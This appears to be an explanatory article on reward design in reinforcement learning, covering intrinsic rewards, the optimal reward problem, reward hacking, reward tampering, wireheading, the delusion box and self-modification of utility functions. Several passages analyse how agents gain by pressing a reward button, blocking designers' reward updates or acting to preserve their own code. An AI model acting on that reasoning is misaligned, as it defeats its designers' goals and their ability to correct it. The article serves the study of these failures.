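# Agents that change their own reward while learning: learned intrinsic rewards and reward tampering

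## The designer's reward, the agent's reward, and how each can change

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a designer writes the reward once and uses it both to train the agent and to judge it, but the designer can also train the agent on one reward and judge it by another. The agent's reward can also change during learning, either because someone has built a rule that adjusts it or because the agent's own actions affect the system that computes it.

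### States, policies and planning

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the state might be the position of the dirt and of the objects in the way. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. It gives either one action or a probability for each possible action.

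The return is the sum of rewards over time. Most agents give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The return from rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts for 0.9³, or 0.729. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines a policy's expected return for any reward function, so the same policy can have a different expected return under each one.

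An agent learns when experience changes its policy or its knowledge. It plans when it works out what to do from what it already knows, before acting. Planning needs a model, which predicts the states that will follow an action. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe an agent that does both. It learns its model by counting: if it has taken an action in some state ten times and landed in a particular next state seven times, it puts the probability of that landing at 0.7. It then plans by simulating a set number of steps, d, which is its planning depth. The score of action a in state s is

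Q(d, s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(d − 1, s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and every score at depth 0 is zero. The agent takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties at random. It therefore acts at random at depth 0, and at depth 1 it chooses whichever action gives the most reward on the next step. The calculation ignores reward more than d steps away.

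Many agents don't use a model. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the return for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action it just tried slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new state. Such an agent has no planning depth, but it has other limits, such as how much it can learn in one lifetime.

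### Evaluation and guidance

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two uses of reward, evaluation and guidance. The designer judges the agent's behaviour by the objective reward, while the agent uses the agent reward to plan or learn. The objective return is the average objective reward per step over a record of everything the agent saw and did. The agent acts to raise the average of the agent reward over the same record. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both purposes, so the two averages are equal.

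The discount factor, γ, is part of what guides the agent's learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis point out that when the designer scores an agent by the total food it eats in its lifetime, the scoring method doesn't depend on the γ the agent uses to learn. An agent with exactly the objective reward can still score poorly because it discounts future rewards too steeply.

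The two rewards go by several names. Sorg and colleagues call the agent's reward "internal", while Everitt and colleagues call it "observed" and the designer's reward "intended". The papers also make different assumptions about the designer's reward. Bratman and colleagues assume that the designer knows the objective reward and can compute it, then ask whether the agent would do better with a different one. Opryshko and colleagues assume that the agent never sees the intended reward. One reason, given in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is that human preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent gets an approximation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does. The designer in the first setting deliberately withholds a usable reward that the designer in the second would provide if possible. Applying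 results from one setting to the other therefore requires further argument.

Many agent rewards include an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself rather than receiving from the task. The most common kind is an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting or learning about the unfamiliar. Barto and colleagues warn against making too much of the word "intrinsic", because every reward signal in an animal arises inside the brain, and the signal for food depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum.

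### How the agent's reward comes to differ

Most often the designer picks a different reward before training starts. Mathewson (2024) collects examples in *The Reward Problem*. OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota received a mixture of signals from the game, weighted by expert opinion about what leads to a win. Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress around the track and lost some for leaving it or hitting a wall. Behind a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow and collect its progress reward without risking a crash, so the designers had to add a reward for overtaking. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a general scheme in which a teacher replaces the original reward with one that speeds up learning, and can issue a new one each round as the learner's policy changes. An agent that keeps one reward function for its whole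 lifetime is a fixed-reward agent, even if that function is not the objective reward. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent reward that makes a given agent earn the most objective return.

A learning rule can also choose the agent's reward function while the agent runs, which makes the agent an adaptive-reward agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced one such rule, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. PGRD adjusts the parameters of a planning agent's reward in small steps that raise the objective return. Bratman and colleagues describe the arrangement as one learner inside another. At each step, an outer "critic" sets the reward function of an inner "actor", and the actor uses it to choose an action. The critic then receives the resulting objective reward, which is the designer's own measure and drives every change to the actor's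 reward.

The agent's actions can also alter its reward directly. Some physical apparatus (sensors, a program, perhaps a person who gives feedback) produces the reward, and an agent that acts in the same world may be able to interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. The researchers also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that keeps its reward at the maximum. A reward-maximizing agent has reason to make such a change whenever it raises the agent reward, regardless of its effect on objective return.

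The objective reward can also change, because designers change their minds and discover mistakes. They then update the agent reward to match it again. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such an update as a form of tampering, so an agent can tamper by keeping its reward the same.

### Food and a button

An invented example shows why a different reward can help or harm an agent. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but a wall keeps it in place if it steps left from cell 0. Food lies in cell 4, four steps away. Eating it gives a reward of 1, after which the agent starts again in cell 0 with fresh food in cell 4 and no memory of where it has been. The designer judges the agent by how many meals it eats. The agent has a correct model of the corridor, uses a discount factor of 0.9 and plans two steps ahead.

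From cell 0 no two-step plan reaches the food, so both actions score zero and the agent picks at random. It moves randomly until it reaches cell 2, where the plan "right, right" scores 0.9, which it follows. Reaching cell 2 takes six steps on average and reaching the food takes two more, so the agent eats once every eight steps on average, for an objective return of 0.125 per step. An agent with a planning depth of four would earn twice that return. From cell 0 it would score a step to the right at 0.729 and a step to the left at zero, so it would walk straight to the food.

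A bonus for novelty can break the tie. Sorg and colleagues use 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took a given action in a given state. A simpler version counts the steps since the agent was last in a cell, gives the full bonus for a cell it has never entered, and multiplies the result by 0.1. A step right from cell 0 then leads to two new cells and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, while a step left wastes a move against the wall and scores 0.09. Going right also scores higher in every later cell, so the agent eats every four steps, for an objective return of 0.25. The bonus doubles the number of meals, even though the designer doesn't value novelty itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) also describe an older remedy that leaves the reward unchanged, which they credit to Claude Shannon's work of 1950. It adds an estimate of future reward at the last simulated state.

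Suppose next that the agent can press a button, from any cell, that sets its reward reading for that step to the maximum, 10. A press does not move the agent. The scores in cell 0 become:

| First action in cell 0 | Food only | Food and bonus | Food, bonus and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.19 | 9.1 |
| Press | – | – | 19.0 |

The scores for left and right have jumped because each plan now ends with a press. Pressing twice scores higher than either, and the agent faces the same choice after each press, so it keeps pressing. Even in cell 3, one step from the food, eating and then pressing scores 10.1, while pressing twice scores 19. The agent's reading is 10 on every step, and the number of meals falls to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, has much the same trap in the form of a grid tile that lets the agent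 replace all its later rewards with the largest number the program can safely store, about 10¹⁶.

Giving more weight to future rewards would not stop the agent from pressing the button. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, pressing the button yields 1 in every state, and no action that serves the task yields more than some r below 1. With discount factor γ, pressing forever earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible. Doing one useful action first and then pressing forever earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive for every discount factor. The proof requires that the button be available in every state and always yield the maximum reward, and few real weaknesses in a reward process would meet both conditions.

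It also assumes that the agent knows what the button does. An agent that learns its model by counting has to press the button once to find out. The original bonus of Sorg and colleagues would encourage this, since it rewards actions the agent has not taken lately as well as places it has not visited lately, and it is the same whether the discovery is useful or ruinous. The outcome also depends on how the agent values the future. Under current-reward planning, the agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. Pressing the button would then be a wasted move worth 0.09, like a step into the wall, and the agent would walk on to the food.

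A rule like PGRD could help or harm here, depending on its input. If it receives the true number of meals, it may lower the agent's reward for pressing the button. If it receives the reading that the button overwrites, it will raise that reward and make the problem worse, even though the adjustment is meant to serve the designer.

### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward in a way its designer did not intend. Opryshko and colleagues call a change of policy a hack if it raises the return on the observed reward and lowers the return on the intended reward. The switch from walking to pressing meets this definition, since the agent's average reading rises from 0.35 per step to 10 while meals fall from 0.25 per step to none. But many hacks leave the reward apparatus unchanged. Opryshko and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to stack blocks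 but could flip a block over instead, because the reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes "farming", in which an agent drops a key and picks it up again because every pick-up earns reward.

Reward tampering is narrower and means improperly influencing the process that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming a badly chosen reward, and they divide tampering into two kinds. Reward-function tampering, which includes the button example, changes the function itself, its output, or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes the information the function reads. For example, if the agent could tape a picture of food over its own camera, the reward function would still work correctly, but on false information.

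Africa and Ting argue that the two problems need different remedies, and the examples support this. Sony's designers dealt with the car that followed its rival by adding a term to the reward. Rewriting the food reward would not solve the button problem, because the button overwrites whatever the designer writes. The agent has to lose either its access to the button or its reason to press it. But the boundary between the two problems is less clear than the definitions suggest. Everitt and colleagues concede that a plain Markov decision process does not determine which actions count as tampering. That depends on which part of the world the designer regards as the reward function, and on what the designer assumed the agent would leave alone.

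"Wireheading" is the oldest of the three words and the least consistently used. It goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use it to mean shortcutting the reward sensor to get the maximum reward. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process and treat it as one kind of reward hacking. Metoyer uses it for an agent that resets the internal "needs" its reward function reads, which is input tampering. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) applies it outside the machine, to a system that changes the preferences of its human user.

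### Three views and what divides them

Sorg, Singh and their collaborators hold that a designer should often give a limited agent a reward different from the objective one, because the objective reward may guide it badly. Everitt and colleagues focus on safety and look for designs in which an agent never gains by changing its reward. A more cautious view of bonuses, from work on reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide learning), is to add only those that leave the best policy for the task unchanged. Potential-based shaping has this property, and *Reward Tweaking* (2020) contrasts it with bonuses that shift the policy towards exploration. The restriction matters because badly designed bonuses can make performance worse, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping*.

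A designer could in principle satisfy all of these views at once, so they conflict less than they seem to. They differ on how limited the agent is, whether anyone can measure the objective return well enough to guide changes to the reward, and whether the agent can influence that measurement. The agent's limits matter because a guarantee about the best policy is of little use to an agent that cannot find that policy.

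## The view that a limited agent does better with a reward of its own

A small bonus for novelty doubled the corridor agent's meals because it made up for a planning depth of two. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg built a general argument from cases like this. They treat an agent's reward as part of its design, like its planning depth or learning rate, so the designer should choose it for the behaviour it produces. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. Its designer wants it to win, but the result comes only once per game, which gives the program little to learn from. A reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives it feedback much sooner, even though capturing queens isn't the designer's goal.

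### The optimal reward problem

Sorg writes the designer's choice as a formula:

R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

Here G is the agent, and G(R) is the same agent equipped with the reward function R. M is the environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ stands for the agent acting in it, which produces a history h, the full record of observations and actions. The sign ~ means that h is a random draw, since chance affects what happens. U(h) is the objective return of that history, and E is its average over all possible histories. The set 𝓡 contains the reward functions the designer is willing to consider, and "arg max" selects the one with the highest average objective return. R appears only inside the agent, so it can affect the objective return only by changing what the agent does.

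Singh and colleagues first stated the problem in 2009 in evolutionary terms. They call the objective return "fitness" and average it over a range of environments as well as over random outcomes. Sorg shows that this version is equivalent to the one with a single environment, because a range of environments can be treated as one environment that starts by picking among them at random.

If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, R* earns at least as much objective return as the objective reward does, since the maximum of a set cannot be lower than any of its members. This holds for every agent and environment, even when the agent discounts future rewards and the designer doesn't. The guarantee is weak, though, because R* may be no better than the objective reward, and an approximation to R* that a designer finds by trying candidates in noisy simulations may do worse.

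An unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. Sorg defines the unlimited case as a free choice among all possible agents, where an agent is any way of turning histories into actions. Given the objective reward, the best of these agents already earns the most objective return possible, so a new reward could not improve its behaviour. A limited agent earns less than that maximum, so a different reward might help it. Sorg concedes that the benefit is not obvious, because an agent that is bad at maximizing the objective reward will usually be bad at maximizing other rewards too. The new reward has to be one that this particular agent can pursue well, and pursuing it has to serve the designer's goal.

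Sorg and colleagues sort agents into six types. The columns of the table show how freely the designer can choose the parts of the agent other than its reward.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the designer's means | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best agent reward | D | E | F |

Each move to the right or downwards widens the designer's choice, so it can't lower the objective return. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. C and F are equal, by the argument about unlimited agents. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B in many environments, which would mean that a well-chosen reward recovers part of the return lost to the agent's limits. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so their experiments compare A with D. That test is easier to pass, because even when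 D beats A, adjusting A's other settings might have improved the return just as much.

### Rewards found by simulated evolution

The first experiments, in 2009, took place in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. In the "hungry-thirsty" version, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner and water in another, choosing both corners at random for each lifetime of 75,000 steps. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on a Q-learning agent, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

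The best reward function gave the agent 1.0 for having just eaten while thirsty and 0.5 for having just eaten while not thirsty. The penalty per step was 0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.05 for being both. Thirst therefore lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, although the designer's measure doesn't include water. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. When the preference for water was too strong, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

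The food-based reward was a fairly strong baseline, since Singh and colleagues let it take two arbitrary values, one for eating and one for everything else. The simplest version, which gives a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. They suggest this is probably because the agent's estimates start near zero, so a small negative reward on ordinary steps makes everything it has already tried look worse than what it hasn't. Without negative rewards, the agent loses this incentive to explore.

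The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes, again in random corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In the "constant" condition there is food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the "step" condition the agent lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes are empty for the first half. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an expanded account from 2010, list the winning values:

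| State of the agent and the boxes | Constant | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

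The rewards in both columns favour opening a box, whether or not the agent then eats. In the step condition, the agent therefore practises on empty boxes for 10,000 steps, when it cannot raise its fitness. When food appears, it immediately starts collecting it at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the best food-based reward still has to learn that boxes matter. The agent with the winning reward also learns a better routine. It runs back and forth between the boxes, which takes less than the ten steps a box stays open on average, while the food-based agent mostly waits beside one box. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents often didn't stop to eat.

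The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg tested a Q-learning agent in a world where a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish is worth 1, but the agent has to carry a worm to the pond, uneaten, to get a fish. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best agent reward is high for worms and heavily negative for fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would die before it caught enough to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward is positive for fish and negative for worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait. An agent with the designer's own values, plus whatever constant helps it most, doesn't start fishing until its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps.

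### Why intrinsic and extrinsic reward form a continuum

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when an animal acts for a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when it acts for the sake of the activity. Clark Hull's older theory traced curiosity to needs like hunger, holding that an animal explores because exploring has led to food before. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this theory. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the reward for exploring as built in by evolution, like the reward for food.

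In the box experiment, a single search produced both kinds of reward. It had no separate category for play, and rewards for eating and for opening boxes both emerged because both raised fitness. The two rewards differ in how directly the behaviour leads to fitness. Eating is one step away from it, while opening an empty box contributes to it thousands of steps later. Singh and colleagues extend the point to animals, for whom sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, though both only predict it. Because directness varies by degree, they find no feature that marks a reward as one kind or the other. The experiment supports this account of where such rewards could come from, but it can't show that animal rewards arose this way.

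Sorg points to a similar idea in economics. Samuelson and Swinkels argued in 2006 that a general fear of snakes makes up for humans' poor ability to tell them apart, which is why people stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless.

### Limits on planning, perception and modelling

The 2009 experiments mostly concern agents with too little time to learn. Sorg and colleagues asked whether a reward could also make up for limits that more experience can't remove. Their main test world is a three-by-three grid whose rows are corridors connected only at the left end. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The objective return is the average number of worms eaten per step.

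In the first experiment, the agent could see the worm, and the researchers varied its planning depth from 0 to 9. The agent reward was a weighted sum of two features. The first was 1 when the agent had just eaten, and the second was recency, the 1 − 1/c bonus for actions the agent had not taken lately. For each depth, the researchers searched for the best pair of weights, then scored that pair in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

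The reward made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acts at random, or at depths 8 and 9, because the agent never needs to look more than eight steps ahead to reach a worm. At the depths in between, the best reward raised the objective return substantially. At some of them, the agent did at least as well as an agent that used the objective reward and planned two steps further. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit, with the largest benefit at some intermediate level. A reward works by steering the agent's planning, so it helps most when the agent can plan well enough to be steered but not well enough to do without help.

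The second experiment gives the agent unlimited planning depth but hides the worm until the agent stands on it. The agent still builds its model as if its current observation were the full state of the world.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best agent reward | 0.0745 |
| Unlimited agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

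The agent with the objective reward did about 700 times worse than chance. Its score amounts to fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. At first it doesn't know where food is, so all its options look equal and it wanders at random until it finds a worm. From then on, its model predicts from past experience that stepping into that corridor end will sometimes reveal food. The model can't represent that the agent has just emptied the spot and that the next worm is always somewhere else, so it "hallucinates" food there, as Singh and colleagues put it.

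Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance of finding food there, but the estimate stays above zero. Everywhere else it is zero, because the agent has either looked there and found nothing or never tried the relevant action, and in its model an untried action has no effect. So the agent keeps returning to the one place where it expects food, while the new worm is in another corridor. A random agent has no such expectation and eventually finds the worm. Deeper planning would not help, because the agent already plans without limit and its plan is the best one under its model, but the model is wrong.

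The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating, because recency had to outweigh the imagined food. The agent's model is as wrong as before, but the agent now searches the corridors in turn and eats about every 13 steps, compared with about every 9 for the unlimited agent. The recency bonus never fades, and it shouldn't, because the agent has to search again after every meal.

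Two further experiments tested an agent whose model fails in one place. In the "dark room" world, two adjoining squares look identical to the agent. With the objective reward, it repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and earned 0.0138 per step. Sorg and colleagues added a feature that measures how badly the agent has recently predicted the result of an action, and another that rewards rarely tried actions so that the agent builds a model. The best reward penalized prediction errors heavily. With it, the agent learned to walk around the room and earned 0.0895 per step, almost as much as the 0.0903 earned by the best agent that avoids the room.

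In the "windy" world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the best reward raised the return from 0.0335 to 0.0806. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 in the windy world, and a single set of rounded weights worked well in both. The researchers call this a small and preliminary sign that such rewards can carry over. The same kind of mistake lowers the agent's return in both worlds, so the result doesn't show that the weights would suit a very different world.

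The last experiment comes closest to testing whether B could have caught up with E. It uses Acrobot, a standard problem in which the agent swings a two-jointed arm until the tip rises above a line. The agent is a Q-learner that divides the arm's possible positions and speeds into bins, and the researchers varied the number of bins. A reward for the height of the tip, minus 0.1 per step, beat the objective reward for every number of bins except the smallest. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than changing the number of bins. But the researchers didn't vary anything else about the learning algorithm, so a different algorithm might have closed the gap.

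### Rewards that depend on expectations and comparisons

The recency bonus changes as the agent gains experience, though the formula behind it stays the same. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, studied another reward of this kind. They wanted to explain why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Their agent reward is

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

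where r is the objective reward for the current step. The second term subtracts Q(s, a), the agent's current estimate of the return from that action, so a reward counts for less once the agent has come to expect it. The third term subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ (rho). The researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that gave a Q-learning agent the most objective return, in grid worlds with food in one square. These are average totals over a lifetime in the seven-by-seven grid:

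| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent can remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Dubey and colleagues explain the gains with the example of a row of four squares with food at the far end. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square yields −0.95, so the agent soon rates the squares it has visited below those it hasn't and moves on. The food yields only 0.05, but that is still enough to keep the agent there.

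The same arithmetic explains why the agent copes when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that sits on the food and receives 1 per step learns to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. When the food leaves, the agent receives 0 per step, and its estimate takes a long time to fall because it is so high. The comparing agent values the square at only 0.05/0.01, or 5, and loses 0.95 on each step after the food has gone. Adding the expectation term lowers the value to about 1.04, and the agent with this term leaves soonest.

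But these rewards need careful tuning. In a larger grid with sparser rewards, an agent using only the comparison term earned 103, and adding the expectation term raised this to 130. In a simplified version of that grid, each meal sent the agent back to the start. The agent had come to rate the start very low after many unrewarded visits, so it began taking detours to delay eating. The expectation term prevented this, because with it a reward of zero counts as a gain when the agent expected something worse.

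The researchers also tested the idea on a choice among ten options with random payoffs. When the average payoffs kept drifting, an agent with a fixed aspiration level did worse than one using the objective reward. When the averages stayed the same, an agent whose aspiration level rose over time earned 4,796, compared with 4,384 for the objective reward, but an agent using a standard exploration rule that favours uncertain options earned 4,876. A changed reward can compensate for a weak learning method, but a better method may make it unnecessary. This fits the optimal reward argument that the gain from a changed reward depends on the agent's limits.

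### The cost of the search

All these rewards came from a search outside the agent's lifetime, and the comparisons don't count the computation that search used. Testing each of the 54,000 reward functions for one 10,000-step lifetime would take 540 million steps, and the real search used more, since it also tried several learning rates and exploration rates. The agent with the winning reward is then compared with one that got no benefit from such a search. A designer who could run that much simulation of a single, unchanging world might do better to use it to learn a good policy directly.

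The defence is that one search can find a reward that serves many lifetimes. Because the boxes are in different corners each time, an agent can't simply inherit the routes learned in an earlier life. But opening boxes leads to food in every lifetime, so the reward can pass on that knowledge while each agent learns the locations for itself. Evolution likewise spreads the effort of its search across generations. Singh and colleagues say they were not concerned with efficiency, and they still think people should avoid putting hints about how to do a task into the reward by hand. The rewards that worked in their experiments came from extensive search.

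Better search methods reduce the work of finding a good reward. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies small programs and keeps the most successful, to evolve programs that computed rewards in the hungry-thirsty world. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the winner of the 2009 search, which tried only a coarse grid of values. Adding the agent's position as an input slowed the search for about ten generations but then produced a slightly better reward. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed progress relatively little.

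In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for a reward function is most likely to be worthwhile when the agent will face a range of environments, when its environment changes, or when its lifetime is short. Other work carries out the search during the agent's lifetime, as PGRD does for a single planning agent. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, a population of simulated creatures modify their own reward functions as they learn, without outside intervention, and abandon a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to harm them.

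### Whether the objective reward is measured correctly

The formula also depends on U(h) being given. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and leaves the problem of working them out to other research. He mentions a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder because nobody thought to penalize it. Searching for the best agent reward would not correct that mistake. If the objective reward has no penalty for driving on the shoulder, the search would select whichever agent reward gets the car to its destination fastest, even if the car uses the shoulder.

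A small measurement error does limited harm. Suppose the measured average return for every candidate reward is within e of the true one. The reward that the search selects has a measured return at least as high as the objective reward's, so its true return can be at most 2e lower.

That reasoning fails if the agent can influence the measurement. In the corridor with the button, an agent that presses it gets a reading of 10 per step but eats nothing. If the search used that reading as its score, e would be at least 10, while the best possible true return is 0.25. The search would pick a reward that makes the agent press the button, and a more thorough search would find such a reward more reliably.

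None of the experiments here could reveal this problem, because in each one the simulator counted the meals and the agent couldn't alter the count. Natural selection works without such a count. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates agents that inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations. Agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children, so positive rewards for food evolve without anyone scoring the agents. A designer, however, has to score the agents, which gives a capable agent a measurement to influence.

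## The view that an agent should never gain by changing its reward

A designer can protect the measuring apparatus from tampering, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most protections, so they try to remove its reason to interfere. Most of the results concern idealized agents that plan well and know what their actions do. They show what such an agent has reason to do, but don't establish how a trained program will behave.

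### The delusion box

The button in the corridor changes only the agent's reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and gives the agent control over everything it perceives. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever comes back from the world and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves everything unchanged.

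Ring and Orseau's four agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. They differ mainly in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects to earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), because even without a box the agent can't earn more than 1. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), so an agent that expects to earn 0.5 honestly will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

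The goal-seeking agent gets value once, when it reaches its goal, and that value halves with every step it takes to get there. The goal is a condition on what the agent observes, so the box can meet it by showing the agent the right observations. Suppose the goal takes 20 steps to reach in the world but only three faked observations in the box. The box is then worth using if the probability that it works exceeds 2³⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 131,000.

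The prediction-seeking agent values predicting its next observation, so it has the box send something perfectly predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It values observations that rule out possible explanations of the world, and it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output of its own program.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves when they use the box, because they have to replace their real observations. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only the reward and can still observe its surroundings. Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero forever. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is then 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an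 agent whose only aim is to survive. This equivalence depends on the simplified case, and Ring and Orseau offer it as an argument, not a general theorem.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent would not suit a designer who needs clean floors or good chess, because it would clean or play only in order to learn.

### Three ways to value a changed self

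The delusion box falsifies the agent's evidence but doesn't change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their goal. In its model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function the agent will have on the next step. A utility function gives each history a value between 0 and 1, and a conventional reward is a special case. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a policy maps whole histories to actions and so already includes the agent's learning rule.

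Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of the future. A "hedonistic" agent at step t adds up

u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …

where h_t is the history up to step t and each u is the utility function the agent will hold by then. An "ignorant" or a "realistic" agent uses its present function throughout:

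u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + …

The ignorant agent predicts future histories as if its current policy will choose every later move, while the realistic agent predicts that it will choose different moves if its utility function changes.

Suppose, for example, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step while it tries to win but would average 0.1 if it stopped trying. With this discount factor, a constant reward per step is worth ten times that amount in total, counting from the next move.

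| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

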